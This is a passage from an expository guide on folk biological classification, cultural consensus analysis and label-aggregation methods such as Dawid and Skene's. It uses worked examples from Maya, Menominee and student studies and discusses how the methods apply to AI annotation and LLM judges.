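Pile sorts show which items people group together, but not everything they believe about the groups. Researchers can learn more by taking a sentence people actually say, replacing some of its words with blanks, and filling the blanks with items from the free lists. For example, "My son got a cough from the cold air" becomes "Can you get ___ from ___?" Combining 20 illnesses with 15 possible causes makes 300 yes-or-no questions that everyone can answer.

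Garro used question frames to compare curers with other residents of Pichátaro, a Mexican town. Ross and Medin (2011), in *Culture and Cognition*, report that the two groups shared a model of illness, and that the curers agreed with one another more than the other residents did. About 30 years after Garro's study, Ross and others found that curers and non-curers still agreed, but that staff at the clinic and pharmacies disagreed with them systematically.

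A list of questions can build in the researcher's own scheme. Suppose a designer asks only whether each illness comes from a virus, a bacterium or a gene. If everyone in a town answers no to all three for some illness, the results will show perfect agreement, even if half the town blames anger and the other half blames cold air. The question "Is a white sucker a garbage fish?" assumes that garbage fish are a category at all. It's therefore safer to take both the items and the question frames from what people say, and to let people reject a question as senseless.

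Translation can also bring in another conceptual scheme. In *The Evolution of Inclusive Folk-Biological Labels and the Cultural Maintenance of Meaning*, Hong (2023) showed people in southwest China pictures of animals and asked "Does this belong to X?", where X was a word in the local language. To choose these words, Hong first interviewed knowledgeable speakers and relied heavily on translators to match each local term with a Mandarin one.

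### Agreement about everyday kinds

The anthropologist Brent Berlin proposed that people everywhere classify living things at a small number of levels, or *ranks*. Atran and colleagues give these examples:

| Rank | Examples |
|---|---|
| Folk kingdom | animal, plant |
| Life form | bird, fish, tree |
| Generic species | robin, shark, oak |
| Folk specific | white oak, poodle |
| Folk varietal | spotted white oak, toy poodle |

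The claim is that all folk taxonomies share the same ranks, not the same groups. Most categories in each are *generic species*, everyday kinds such as oak and robin. These often match a biological species or genus, at least for large animals and flowering plants, but a single everyday kind of insect or moss may cover a whole biological family or more.

Atran and colleagues pooled studies in which Menominee, other American and lowland Maya adults sorted mammals, birds, reptiles, trees, palms and freshwater fish. The correlation between the folk taxonomies and the scientific one averaged 0.75 at the level of generic species, and was about 0.5 when higher levels were included. Much of the remaining difference came from people's attention to size. The Itza' Maya also grouped bats with birds, and poisonous coral snakes with vipers.

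Two groups' taxonomies can each correlate at 0.75 with scientific taxonomy but correlate with each other at as little as 2 × 0.75² − 1 = 0.125, if they depart from it in opposite directions. Agreement between groups therefore has to be tested directly. In a study of birds, Itza' Maya, American birdwatchers and American novices shared much of one classification, though the groups also differed reliably.

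People also seem to reason from everyday kinds. Medin and Atran describe experiments in which Itza' adults and American students learned that, say, all black vultures could catch an invented disease, then judged whether all, a few or no members of a broader category could catch it too. Both groups readily extended a property from one sort of vulture to vultures in general, but were much less willing to extend it from vultures to birds.

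This is odd, because American students often know very little about everyday kinds. In tests by Rosch, who proposed the prototype account, they did better with "tree" and "fish" than with categories such as "maple" and "trout", which she had expected them to find the most natural. In a survey at Northwestern University, fewer than half of the students had heard of the alder or the buckeye, both common around the campus. The students apparently assume that oaks have something important in common, without knowing much about oaks.

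Two people may label the same thing at different levels of specificity without disagreeing. A labeller from the city might tag a photograph "fish" where an angler would write "white sucker". A designer can check for this by offering the labeller the narrower term before recording a conflict.

### Similar sorts, different conclusions

López and colleagues (1997) compared Itza' elders with students at the University of Michigan. Each group sorted its local mammals, and the members of each group agreed strongly with one another. The researchers then used the sorts to predict how people would reason.

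Suppose one new disease affects coyotes and wolves, and another affects coyotes and cows. If people use their taxonomy to judge which is more likely to affect all mammals, they should pick the disease of coyotes and cows, because it already affects two very different animals. Coley, Shafto and colleagues report in *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction* that the students chose the more varied pair 96% of the time, and the Itza' only 38%.

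The Itza' had reasons for their answers. One woman had to judge whether a disease of rats and pocket mice would spread more widely than a disease of tapirs and squirrels. She expected it would, because rats and mice live closely enough to infect each other, whereas she thought the other disease probably needed something like a biting bat to carry it between such different animals. Her reasoning seems at least as sensible as assuming that a disease found in more varied animals will spread more widely.

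Americans also differ among themselves, not only from the Maya. When other researchers put similar questions to American tree experts, park maintenance workers also chose the varied pair less often than chance would predict. Taxonomists and landscapers favoured variety, though far less than the students had. One expert expected a disease of river birches to spread because birches catch everything, and then expected a disease of ginkgos to spread because anything that can infect a ginkgo must be powerful. Both answers can be right, though he felt he had contradicted himself.

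Whether two groups make the same predictions can also depend on the property they are asked about. In another study, commercial fishermen and students learned that two sea creatures shared either "a property called theta" or "a disease called theta", and predicted which other creatures would have it. Both groups relied on similarity when it was called a property. When it was called a disease, the students still relied on similarity, but the fishermen also considered the food chain and expected predators to catch the disease from their prey.

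### Occupation and purpose

The Wisconsin fish experts differed by community, but experts can also differ by occupation. Medin and colleagues (1997) found that taxonomists, landscapers and maintenance workers around Chicago categorised trees differently, which Ross and Medin attribute more to the groups' goals than to their knowledge. Someone who plants trees along streets, for example, has reason to group together those that survive there, even if they aren't closely related.

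Boster and Johnson (1989) asked expert fishermen and college students to sort pictures of fish. The students relied mainly on the shapes in the pictures, while the fishermen gave more weight to how people use the fish. Boster and Johnson argue that the students' classification was a coherent default, not a confused version of the experts'. In their view, anyone could reach it by looking at the pictures, and the fishermen had replaced it with one that suited their goals.

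Expertise doesn't always move people away from biology, however. In the bird study, people sorted pictures of birds from the Chicago area and from Guatemala. The average correlations with the scientific taxonomy were:

| | Chicago-area birds | Guatemalan birds |
|---|---|---|
| American novices | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| Itza' Maya | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| American birdwatchers | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Although Chicago's birds were new to the Itza', they classified them more like scientists do than the American novices did. Birdwatchers probably came closest because telling species apart is a large part of their hobby, whereas fishermen have other goals. A designer therefore can't assume that experts will agree with one another, or that their labels will be closer to biology than those of novices.

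Experience and purpose also affect which members of a category people consider good examples. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, asked 24 tree experts and 20 novices to rate 48 trees as examples of "tree". Experts preferred tall trees without undesirable features, and novices preferred trees with familiar names. Neither group considered the average sort of tree the best example. For the Itza', the best examples of birds are big game birds such as the ocellated turkey, whereas Americans tend to treat small songbirds as representative. An image generator that responds to "draw a bird" with a songbird therefore matches one group's best example and not the other's, even if both groups agree about which animals are birds.

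### Shared taxonomies and different ecologies

San José, in the lowland forest of northern Guatemala, has three groups of residents: the native Itza', Spanish-speaking Ladinos, and Q'eqchi' Maya from the highlands. Most of the Ladinos and Q'eqchi' arrived in the 1970s. Men in all three groups farm, hunt and collect forest products, and the groups' folk taxonomies have a similar structure.

Researchers asked residents how plants, animals and people affect one another. In *The Cultural Mind*, Atran, Medin and Ross report that these mental models of nature differ dramatically both between and within groups. The Itza' also farm the forest much more sustainably than their neighbours.

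A taxonomy leaves out most of what an assistant needs to predict where people will differ. Two farmers could both group howler monkeys with spider monkeys but disagree about whether monkeys help the forest by scattering seeds. An assistant that learned only the farmers' taxonomy would find no disagreement, but its advice about hunting monkeys could make sense to one farmer and not to the other.

It's less clear that beliefs about the forest explain how people farm it. Comparing groups in the same place makes it unlikely that soil or climate is responsible, but the Itza' have lived there for centuries longer than the other groups. People might also learn such beliefs from farming carefully.

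### "Plant", "animal" and other broad words

People agree less about broad words than specific ones. Hong collected answers from 23 ethnolinguistic groups in southwest China and from Mandarin speakers, with 10–25 people in each community. Everyone agreed on the names of particular everyday animals. But in every community except the Mandarin speakers, people disagreed about which animals the broadest word covered.

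Among Yi speakers in one town in Sichuan, 42% applied the word to all the animals, 33% to mammals and birds but not to insects, worms and other small creatures, and 25% to mammals alone. Nobody included the small creatures but left out birds, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the differences. People seem to be applying the same word at different levels of a similar hierarchy.

Hong suggests that people have few chances in everyday talk to learn what such a word covers. A villager may say that bears are dangerous and that some spiders are inedible, but rarely needs a word for both. Schools and scriptures can supply the missing examples. Christian missionaries among the Lisu people coined *huashihuazhi*, literally "all kinds of meat", to mean animals in general. In Fugong, a largely Christian county, 18 of the 22 people Hong asked knew the word, and 14 gave it the full meaning. In a less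 religious Lisu area, 2 of 18 knew it.

The Lisu comparison is fairly good evidence that religion can spread a broad word. The evidence about schooling is weaker. Many Mandarin speakers told Hong that they had learned their word for "animal" at school, but across the whole sample, years of education didn't predict how broadly people used their own language's word.

Broad words also change over time. An early Chinese text uses *chong* for every animal, including humans, while other texts from about the same period use it only for small creatures such as insects. By the end of the eighth century, only the narrow meaning was common. The modern word for "animal", *dongwu*, literally means "moving thing". In 1864, translators of a book on international law used it for "movable property". It became the standard word for "animal" only in the early twentieth century, when Chinese textbooks borrowed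 that use from Japanese translations of Western science.

Words one level down can also vary in what they cover. The usual Zapotec word for birds, *vigini*, leaves out hawks, owls and hummingbirds. Schooling doesn't guarantee agreement either. Hong cites 1980s research in which some New Zealand pupils aged 15 and 16 didn't count spiders, worms or fish as animals.

A missing or narrow word doesn't prove that people lack the concept. Tzotzil speakers have no noun for "plant", but they mark plants in conversation with special grammatical words. For an assistant, the word can still matter as much as the concept. Given the rule "report any sick animal", one user might report a sick hen while another ignores it because they don't call hens animals, even if both know what hens and cows have in common.

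### Why people converge

People may agree on everyday kinds because nature has a structure they can see. Owls breed with owls and produce more owls, and there is no smooth series of creatures between an owl and a bat. The Itza' performance on Chicago's birds supports this, since they could hardly have learned the classification from American biologists.

But the American novices did poorly even with their local birds, which suggests that the structure is not plain to see. Medin and Atran suggest that people need experience to learn which features to attend to, or that pictures leave out too much. The match with science is also not fully independent, because scientific classification grew out of folk classification, and biologists may have inherited some groupings that people like to make for other reasons.

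Atran prefers to explain the agreement partly by shared cognition. He thinks humans evolved to sort living things into ranked groups and to assume that each everyday kind has a hidden nature, or *essence*, that makes its members what they are. Four-year-olds in the United States, Mexico and Brazil expect a calf raised by pigs to grow into a cow. The students who reasoned from "oak" while knowing little about oaks also fit this account, because experience can't easily explain their confidence.

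Sceptics reply that many supposed universals reflect similar experiences, according to Alcántara-Salinas and colleagues' summary of the debate. Most children have seen that animals have young of their own kind. The students grew up with English names such as "red oak" and "white oak", from which they could infer that oaks belong together. The researchers found the same pattern for names that don't share a word, such as "poodle" and "dog", but the students may still have relied on other things they had heard about dogs.

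Other researchers explain folk taxonomies by usefulness. The Tzeltal Maya have detailed names for caterpillars, including some they eat and others that damage their crops, but they take little interest in butterflies. Usefulness clearly affects what people name, but it can't fully explain folk taxonomies, because the Itza' also classify many plants they don't use.

The explanations are compatible, and I suspect each is partly right. People are probably predisposed to look for natural kinds, and they find them because local species differ sharply. Use and experience then determine how much detail people learn and which other groupings they add.

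### What a designer can expect

For plants and animals, a designer could start from these predictions:

| Question for the assistant | Expected agreement | What to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Are these two the same everyday kind? | High, if the creatures are large and people know them | A few sorts to confirm it |
| Is a bat a bird? | Mixed | Yes-or-no answers about borderline cases |
| Does "animal" include worms? | Low where neither school nor religion has fixed the word | Answers from each language community |
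| What else will catch this disease? | Depends on experience with the species | Reasons as well as answers |
| Is it worth keeping or protecting? | Depends on goals and beliefs about ecology | Separate samples by occupation and community |

Most anglers who know the white sucker will probably agree that two specimens are the same kind of fish. They are less likely to agree on which larger group it belongs to, and less likely still on what to do with it. So a designer with money for a hundred interviews should spend most of it on the last two questions rather than on identification.

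These predictions shouldn't be applied to medical advice or hate speech. Hate speech has no counterpart to biological species, whose members produce offspring of the same kind, and Medin and Atran say it is unclear whether anything like Berlin's ranks exists outside biology. People may still agree closely in such domains, as the curers and their neighbours in Pichátaro did about illness. But their agreement didn't extend to the nearby clinic, and a designer couldn't have predicted that limit from the theory of folk taxonomy.

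## Test for a shared answer key and estimate each informant's competence

Suppose a designer asks twenty anglers the same forty yes-or-no questions about local fish, and their answers differ. The anglers may still share an *answer key*, a set of answers that belongs to the group and that some of them know better than others. But the designer doesn't have the key, so they can't mark the answers against it.

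Bernard, in *Cultural Consensus Analysis*, compares the method to recovering a test's lost answer key from people's answers. Tennis players tend to agree on questions about tennis because they know the answers, while other people guess, and guesses match only by chance. So a person who agrees with many others probably knows more. The anthropologist James Boster found some support for this when he led Aguaruna people through gardens and asked them to name the manioc plants. Those who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked again.

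In *Culture as Consensus* (1986), Romney, Weller and Batchelder presented the *cultural consensus model*, which estimates a group's shared answer key and each informant's *cultural competence*. Competence is the probability that the informant knows the group's answer, which can still be wrong.

### What the model assumes

The model has three main assumptions:

1. **Common truth.** Each question has one answer in the key, and it is the same for every informant. This fails if Menominee and European-American anglers have different answers about suckers.
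2. **Local independence.** Apart from the key, nothing makes informants' answers alike. This fails if two anglers fill in the form together, or if they picked up the same mistake from the same guidebook.
3. **Equal difficulty.** An informant is equally likely to know the answer to every question. This fails if some questions are about trout and others are about obscure minnows.

The simplest version also assumes that people who don't know an answer pick one at random, with no leaning towards "yes".

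### From matches to competence

Let D be an informant's competence and L the number of possible answers. An informant who doesn't know the answer still has a 1/L chance of guessing it, so the probability of a correct answer is D + (1 − D)/L. With five options and a competence of 0.7, that is 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76.

Two informants, i and j, can give the same answer in four ways:

- Both know it, with probability DiDj.
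- Only i knows it, and j guesses it: Di(1 − Dj)/L.
- Only j knows it, and i guesses it: Dj(1 − Di)/L.
- Neither knows it, and they make the same guess: (1 − Di)(1 − Dj)/L.

Most of the terms cancel when these are added, leaving

P(match) = DiDj + (1 − DiDj)/L.

The designer can count how often two informants match without knowing any right answers. If they match on a proportion M of the questions, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of DiDj, the *corrected match*:

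(L × M − 1)/(L − 1).

For yes-or-no questions this is 2M − 1, which is zero for people who match half the time, as coin-tossers would.

One pair of informants isn't enough, because a product of 0.48 could come from competences of 0.8 and 0.6, or from 0.96 and 0.5. A third informant settles it. Suppose Dale, Ruth and another angler, Walt, answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Dale and Ruth match on 74, Dale and Walt on 70, and Ruth and Walt on 65. The corrected matches are 0.48, 0.40 and 0.30. Multiplying Dale's two and dividing by the third leaves the square of his competence:

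0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64.

So Dale's competence is 0.8, and the same steps give 0.6 for Ruth and 0.5 for Walt.

With more informants, there are more pairs than competences to estimate, so 41 people make 820 pairs for 41 competences. The equations don't agree exactly because of chance, so a computer searches for the competences whose products come closest to the corrected matches.

### Four students and forty questions

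Romney and colleagues tried the method on a test whose answers they knew. They gave 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, 40 true-or-false statements, such as "Albany is the capital of New York". To show how it works with very few informants, they picked two students of high competence and two of low competence. This table has the number of matches above the diagonal and the corrected matches below it:

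| | Student 2 | Student 5 | Student 9 | Student 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Student 2** | – | 27 | 25 | 22 |
| **Student 5** | 0.35 | – | 34 | 21 |
| **Student 9** | 0.25 | 0.70 | – | 23 |
| **Student 29** | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | – |

Students 5 and 9 match far more often than any other pair, and Student 29 hardly does better than chance with anyone. The competences that fit best are:

| | Student 2 | Student 5 | Student 9 | Student 29 |
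|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from matches | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| From real scores, corrected for guessing | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The method identifies the two good students but gives them different competence estimates, even though their scores were equal. Estimates from so few people are fragile. The calculation that worked for Dale gives Student 5 a competence of 0.99 if we use only Students 2, 5 and 9, but 0.48 if we use Students 5, 9 and 29. The second figure depends heavily on how often Students 5 and 29 matched. They matched 21 times, and one more match would have doubled their corrected match from 0.05 to 0.10.

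The next step is to infer the answer key. By Bayes' rule, if true and false are equally likely beforehand, each student's answer gets a weight of

ln[(1 + D)/(1 − D)],

which is the logarithm of the odds that the student is right. Before rounding of the competences, the weights are about 0.77, 3.04, 2.02 and 0.26. For each statement, add the weights of the students who said "true" and subtract those of the students who said "false". A total of S means that the probability of "true" is 1/(1 + e^−S). Suppose Students 2 and 5 say "true" and the other two say "false". The total is 0.77 + 3.04 − 2.02 − 0.26 = 1.53, so the probability of "true" is about 82%.

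This gave the right answer for 37 of the 40 statements. The model assigned at least 99% confidence to 28 of its 40 answers, and all 28 were right.

It's less clear how much the weights contributed. On thirty of the statements, a simple majority vote would have given the same answers as the model. The students split two against two on the other ten, including all three that the model got wrong. The model got seven of those ten right, about two more than tossing a coin would. The weights could matter more in another group, though, since Student 5 alone almost exactly balances the other three.

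With all 41 students, the competences estimated from matches correlated at 0.93 with those from real scores. In two university examinations, with 60 and 35 students, the correlations were 0.978 and 0.89. This is good evidence that the method can recover competence without an answer key, at least when the questions have factual answers that many people have learned.

The larger group's key was right on 39 of the 40 statements. The exception was the statement that an actor called Burton played Spartacus. Most students marked it true, but Kirk Douglas played the role. This is an error on a trivia test, but "Burton" would be the correct entry if the aim were to record what students believed about the film.

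### Eigenvalues and the one-factor test

The calculation produces competences whether or not the informants share a key, so the designer also has to check that one key fits.

If the informants share one answer key, each entry in the table of corrected matches is the product of two competences. An *eigenvalue* measures how much of a table can be accounted for by products of numbers from a single list. The first eigenvalue is for the list that accounts for the most, and the second is for the list that best accounts for what is left. When the diagonal of the table for Dale, Ruth and Walt holds their squared competences, the first eigenvalue is 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.25 = 1.25 and the others are zero.

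In real data, the first list never accounts for all the agreement, because guesses sometimes match by luck. The *eigenvalue ratio*, the first eigenvalue divided by the second, shows whether the remaining agreement is small by comparison. For the 41 students, the first five eigenvalues were 13.95, 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96. The ratio is about 5.1, and the later values decline slowly, as they would if they were mostly noise. Each person's number on the first list should also be positive, because a negative number would mean that the person tends to give the opposite of the group's answers.

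Romney and colleagues ask for a first factor "several times" as large as the second. Researchers often use a ratio of 3 as the threshold, but a group can pass that while containing two camps. Suppose half the anglers follow one key perfectly and half follow another, and the keys differ on 4 of the 40 questions. Anglers in the same camp have a corrected match of 1, while anglers in different camps match on 90% of the questions, for a corrected match of 0.8. With equal camps, the ratio is

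(1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9.

So the group passes easily, even if the four questions on which the camps differ are the ones about suckers. The ratio falls to 3 only when the camps differ on ten of the forty questions. The designer can look for such camps with a model that allows several answer keys, but has to know to use one.

Labellers who share a habit, such as rarely answering "yes", can also appear to share an answer key. In the kappa example, two labellers who each tagged 10% of photographs as garbage fish at random would match on 82%. Their corrected match is 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64, so each would appear to have a competence of 0.8 while knowing nothing. A team of such labellers would pass the one-factor test, and the resulting key would be "no" for nearly every photograph. Romney and colleagues suggest comparing the results with a version based on covariance, which measures whether two people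 say "yes" to the same items more often than their overall rates predict. For the random labellers, the covariance would be about zero. Balancing the questions also helps, as in the students' test, where 19 statements were true and 21 false.

Some researchers now apply the test to AI-generated informants. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), a language model played four people from each of 20 countries and answered 310 moral dilemmas per country. Every panel passed, with a median ratio of 23.3 for one of the models. This supports the paper's limited claim that the four personas' answers are consistent with one another. But one model wrote all four personas' answers, so they aren't independent, and the ratio doesn't show whether people in those countries share a key.

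### Contagious diseases and cold medicines

Weller had asked people in a Guatemalan town of about 21,000 to classify 27 diseases in two ways. First, is the disease contagious? Second, does it need a "hot" or a "cold" medicine? Many writers had treated the distinction between hot and cold as a shared belief across Latin America. Romney and colleagues ran both sets of answers through the model:

| | Contagion | Hot or cold |
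|---|---|---|
| Informants | 24 | 23 |
| Variance explained by first factor | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| By second factor | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| By third factor | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Negative values on first factor | None | 11 |
| Average correlation between informants | 0.69 | 0.13 |

For contagion, the first factor was more than eight times as large as the second. The informants' average competence was 0.82, and all 24 agreed about nine diseases, including that measles is contagious and arthritis is not.

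For hot and cold, the two factors were about the same size, and nearly half the informants had negative values. The researchers analysed the other 12 separately to see whether they shared a key of their own. The first two factors explained 0.24 and 0.22 of the variance, and negative values appeared again. The researchers found no sign of a shared key in either analysis and didn't report one.

A designer could easily have produced an answer key anyway by taking a majority vote. Only 12 of the 23 informants put diabetes among the diseases that don't need cold medicine, but the database would still list it as "not cold." An assistant using the database might then tell a user that people in the town treat diabetes with hot remedies, based on a one-vote majority.

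People did agree about a few diseases. Twenty of the 23 said allergies don't need cold medicine, and 20 said rheumatism does. Agreement that strong is unlikely to be luck, even across 27 diseases. The failed test means no single answer key explains the whole set of answers, so it's still fair to report how many people gave each answer about allergies.

The contagion results also need care. The model classified every disease with more than 99.99% confidence, including tonsillitis, which 14 people considered contagious and 10 didn't. At the average competence of 0.82, each answer has a weight of about 2.3, so a lead of four votes adds up to 9.3, or a probability of about 99.99%. But informants that competent should be right 91% of the time, so the chance that 14 or fewer out of 24 would be right is only about 2 in 100,000. Tonsillitis was probably a harder question than the rest, or people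 had different illnesses in mind.

Romney and colleagues report that, in simulations, the method still worked when questions differed fairly widely in difficulty. They also warn against relying too heavily on the inferred answer to any one question. A designer should therefore keep the vote counts next to the model's confidence, and treat an answer like the one for tonsillitis as contested.

### How many informants are enough

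The model can work with few informants. Romney and colleagues calculate that nine informants with an average competence of 0.7 have at least a 95% chance of identifying the correct answer to each true-or-false question, with at least 99% confidence.

If each informant gives the right answer 85% of the time, each answer has a weight of ln(1.7/0.3) ≈ 1.73. Reaching 99% confidence requires a net weight of about 4.6, so one side has to win by at least three votes. With nine informants, that means a split of at least six to three. The chance that at least six of the nine are right is about 97%.

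To meet the same standard, a designer needs 14 informants if their average competence is 0.6, and 23 if it is 0.5. The researchers advise against taking these figures too literally. Adding a tenth informant with a competence of 0.7 lowers the chance of settling a question to about 95%, because the lead among ten people is always an even number, so one side must lead by at least four.

The calculation treats all informants as equally competent, though the researchers say that unequal competences with the same average never require more people. The other conditions are harder to meet. The informants have to share one answer key and answer independently, the questions have to be about equally difficult, and nobody can be biased towards answering "yes".

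Nine people are also too few to establish that there is only one key. If a quarter of the town's anglers follow a different key, a random sample of nine has a 30% chance of including at most one of them. A single such angler will look like an informant with low competence, and the model will give their answers little weight. So nine may be enough if the designer already has good reason to think the group shares a key. For a mixed town, the designer should sample each community separately and run the test on everyone together.

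### Ratings and pile sorts

Ratings from 1 to 7 and the distances from pile sorts don't fit this derivation, because nobody has a fixed chance of guessing a rating correctly. Researchers use an *informal* version for them:

1. Correlate every informant's answers with every other informant's.
2. Find the eigenvalues of the table of correlations, and check for one large factor with positive values.
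3. Use each informant's value on that factor as a competence score.
4. Average the answers to each question, giving more weight to informants with higher scores.

The scores now show how closely a person's answers follow the shared pattern, rather than estimating the proportion of answers that person knows. Correlation also ignores overall level, so if Ruth rates every fish two points higher than Dale does, their ratings correlate perfectly.

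The key can contain answers that nobody gave. Suppose Dale, Ruth and Walt rate the white sucker's value as food at 2, 6 and 5, and have competence scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The weighted average is (1.6 + 3.6 + 2.5)/1.9 ≈ 4.1. Averaging makes sense for a measurement such as the length of a fish, but here it puts a lukewarm opinion in the key, although one angler dislikes the fish and two like it.

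In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) used the informal version to compare ten language models with World Values Survey respondents in ten countries. They asked each model to answer as someone from a given country and analysed its answers together with the respondents'. In some domains, models scored higher than the respondents. Pothugunta and Lalor rightly warn that this means only that the models were closer to the majority pattern, not that they knew the culture better.

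Their scoring formula divides everyone's value by one close to the highest in the group, so somebody always scores about 1, however weak the agreement. It also drops minus signs. That is harmless when all the values have the same sign, but in the Guatemalan hot-cold data it would have made eleven people who went against the main pattern look like competent informants. Other designers who use the formula should therefore check the signs and the eigenvalue ratio before using the scores.

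### How machine learning estimates labellers' reliability

Machine learning mostly uses a related method that is seven years older. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate, without knowing the patients' true conditions, how often the people who compile medical records make mistakes. In one of their datasets, which *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) reuses, five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale.

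The consensus model gives each informant one number. Dawid and Skene give each labeller a whole table, with the probability of every possible label for every true category. A labeller who recognises trout reliably but often mistakes one minnow for another can therefore have a different error rate for each. The method also estimates how common each category is. It can start from majority votes and then repeat two steps until the results stop changing:

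1. Treat the current labels as true, in proportion to how probable they are, and work out each labeller's table of errors.
2. Use those tables to recalculate how probable each label is.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the method overturns a majority. There are two categories, and 20% of items belong to the first. Three labellers have these probabilities of choosing category 1:

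| | If the item is in category 1 | If it is in category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Labeller 2 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Labeller 3 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The first two choose category 1, and the third chooses category 2. The two possibilities have relative weights of

- category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975
- category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

so the probability of category 1 is only 11%, despite its two votes. This isn't just because category 1 is rare. If the categories were equally common, the probability would still be only about 34%, because the third labeller seldom misses a real case.

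The method handles bad labellers well. Someone who chooses category 1 for 90% of items, whatever they are, has no effect on the result. Someone who is always wrong is as useful as someone who is always right, provided there aren't too many like them, because the method learns to reverse their answers. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) included two such labellers among the twelve in its simulation of labelling shop products. With three labels per product, Dawid and Skene's method scored 0.882 and majority voting scored 0.812. Without those two labellers, the gap shrank to about three percentage points.

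Reversing an informant's answers makes sense only if the questions have correct answers. In the consensus model, consistently contradicting the group is a sign that an informant may not share its answer key. Dawid and Skene's method assumes a true label for every item and has no equivalent of the one-factor test.

Suppose 20 European-American anglers and 10 Menominee anglers label photographs, and only the first group tags suckers as garbage fish. The method will probably classify suckers as garbage fish and record the Menominee anglers as often failing to recognize one. In Kraus and Kroll's terms, *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) recommends the method when disagreement is noise, but not when it is signal.

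Researchers often use Dawid and Skene's method, or something close to it, where it is hard to tell error from real disagreement. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates how reliable people are when they compare a model's answers, including on controversial subjects, and assumes that each comparison has one true preference. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends Dawid and Skene's method for combining labels from several models when Cohen's kappa between them is below 0.4. By contrast, Romney and colleagues think their own assumptions probably fail if the average correlation between informants is much below 0.3. Dawid and Skene's method returns labels even when there is no shared answer, so a designer who works with contested categories should run the one-factor test first.

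In late 2026, these methods are often used to combine scores from several language models that judge other models' output. The error tables are a problem here because they need a lot of data. On a five-point scale, each judge's table has 25 probabilities, so a set of 360 items gives an average of about 14 observations for each. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) replaces the table with one number for the judge's reliability and four for the judge's cutoffs between ratings. On three benchmarks, this matched human ratings better than the other methods Ahn tested, including Dawid and Skene's. It works only if the ratings have an order, so it could help with "how good is this fish to eat?" but not with "what kind of fish is this?"

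AI judges also tend to violate the assumption of independence, which both methods share. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time, but two of them are copies of the same model. The copies answer "yes" and the third judge answers "no". The evidence is balanced because there are only two independent opinions, but a method that counts three will put the probability of "yes" at 80%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) works through a similar case, with two judges that share training data and prompts. Assuming independence there leads to the wrong label, even though the method is given each judge's true error rates.

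*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) recommends choosing judges from different model families because their errors are less likely to coincide. But different models can still make the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate an upper limit on how often two models could agree on a false claim, and some pairs exceeded it. The researchers could tell only because they already had the true answers.

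## Find subcultures when one answer key does not fit

Two camps of anglers can pass the one-factor test together if they agree on most questions. A designer who suspects what the camps are, such as two communities or two professions, can check whether people agree with their own camp more than the shared answer key predicts. Otherwise, the designer can use a statistical model that looks for *subcultures* in the answers alone. A subculture is a subset of informants with its own answer key, and it may not match any group that already has a name.

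### Residual agreement among the fish experts

The Wisconsin fish study shows a difference that the one-factor test misses. Medin and colleagues had the 16 Menominee and 16 European-American experts, who had fished for about 40 years on average, sort 44 kinds of local fish into piles. They then correlated the 32 distance matrices with one another.

By the usual standard, one answer key fit both communities. The first eigenvalue (18.4) was about 7.6 times the second (2.4). The first factor explained 57% of the variance, and every expert had a positive score on it. A designer could easily have stopped there and stored a single classification.

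*Residual agreement* is the agreement between two people that remains after subtracting what the shared key predicts. If two experts have scores of s₁ and s₂ on the first factor, it is

observed correlation − s₁ × s₂.

Menominee experts had an average score of 0.68, and European-American experts 0.82. Suppose a typical Menominee expert's sort correlates at 0.56 with both a European-American expert's sort and another Menominee expert's. The shared key predicts 0.68 × 0.82 ≈ 0.56 for the first pair, which matches the correlation. For the second pair it predicts only 0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 0.46, which is 0.10 too low, so the two Menominee experts have something in common that the shared key doesn't include.

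In the real data, Menominee experts had reliably more residual agreement with one another than with the European-Americans. The European-American experts showed no such difference. Medin and colleagues conclude that both groups share one model of fish and that the Menominee also have another way of organising fish.

This conclusion needs some care because the "shared" key is closer to the European-Americans' sorts. The first factor gives most weight to the people who agree most, and the European-Americans agreed more with one another. That bias may partly explain why they had so little agreement left over.

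The experts' reasons for their piles show what the Menominee had in common:

| Reason for a pile | Menominee | European-American |
|---|---|---|
| Ecology, such as "river fish" | 40% | 6% |
| Biological family or appearance | 33% | 62% |
| Goals, such as "game fish" | 27% | 32% |

Eleven Menominee experts mentioned rivers, streams, lakes or ponds at least once, compared with two European-Americans. The Menominee experts, on average, placed trout near suckers and other fish that live in the same rivers, while the European-Americans placed trout near other fish that anglers want to catch. Yet the two groups' sorts correlated almost equally with scientific taxonomy, at 0.60 and 0.62.

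Part of the difference may come from the method. Four Menominee experts declined to lump or split their first piles, mostly because they had sorted by habitat, and habitats don't nest neatly inside one another. Their matrices had very few distinct distances, which tends to lower their correlations with everyone else's, but the method can't explain the reasons they gave.

### Knowledge that comes to mind

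The European-American experts might have known less about ecology, or they might have known just as much and not thought of it while sorting. Medin and colleagues ran three more experiments that help tell these explanations apart.

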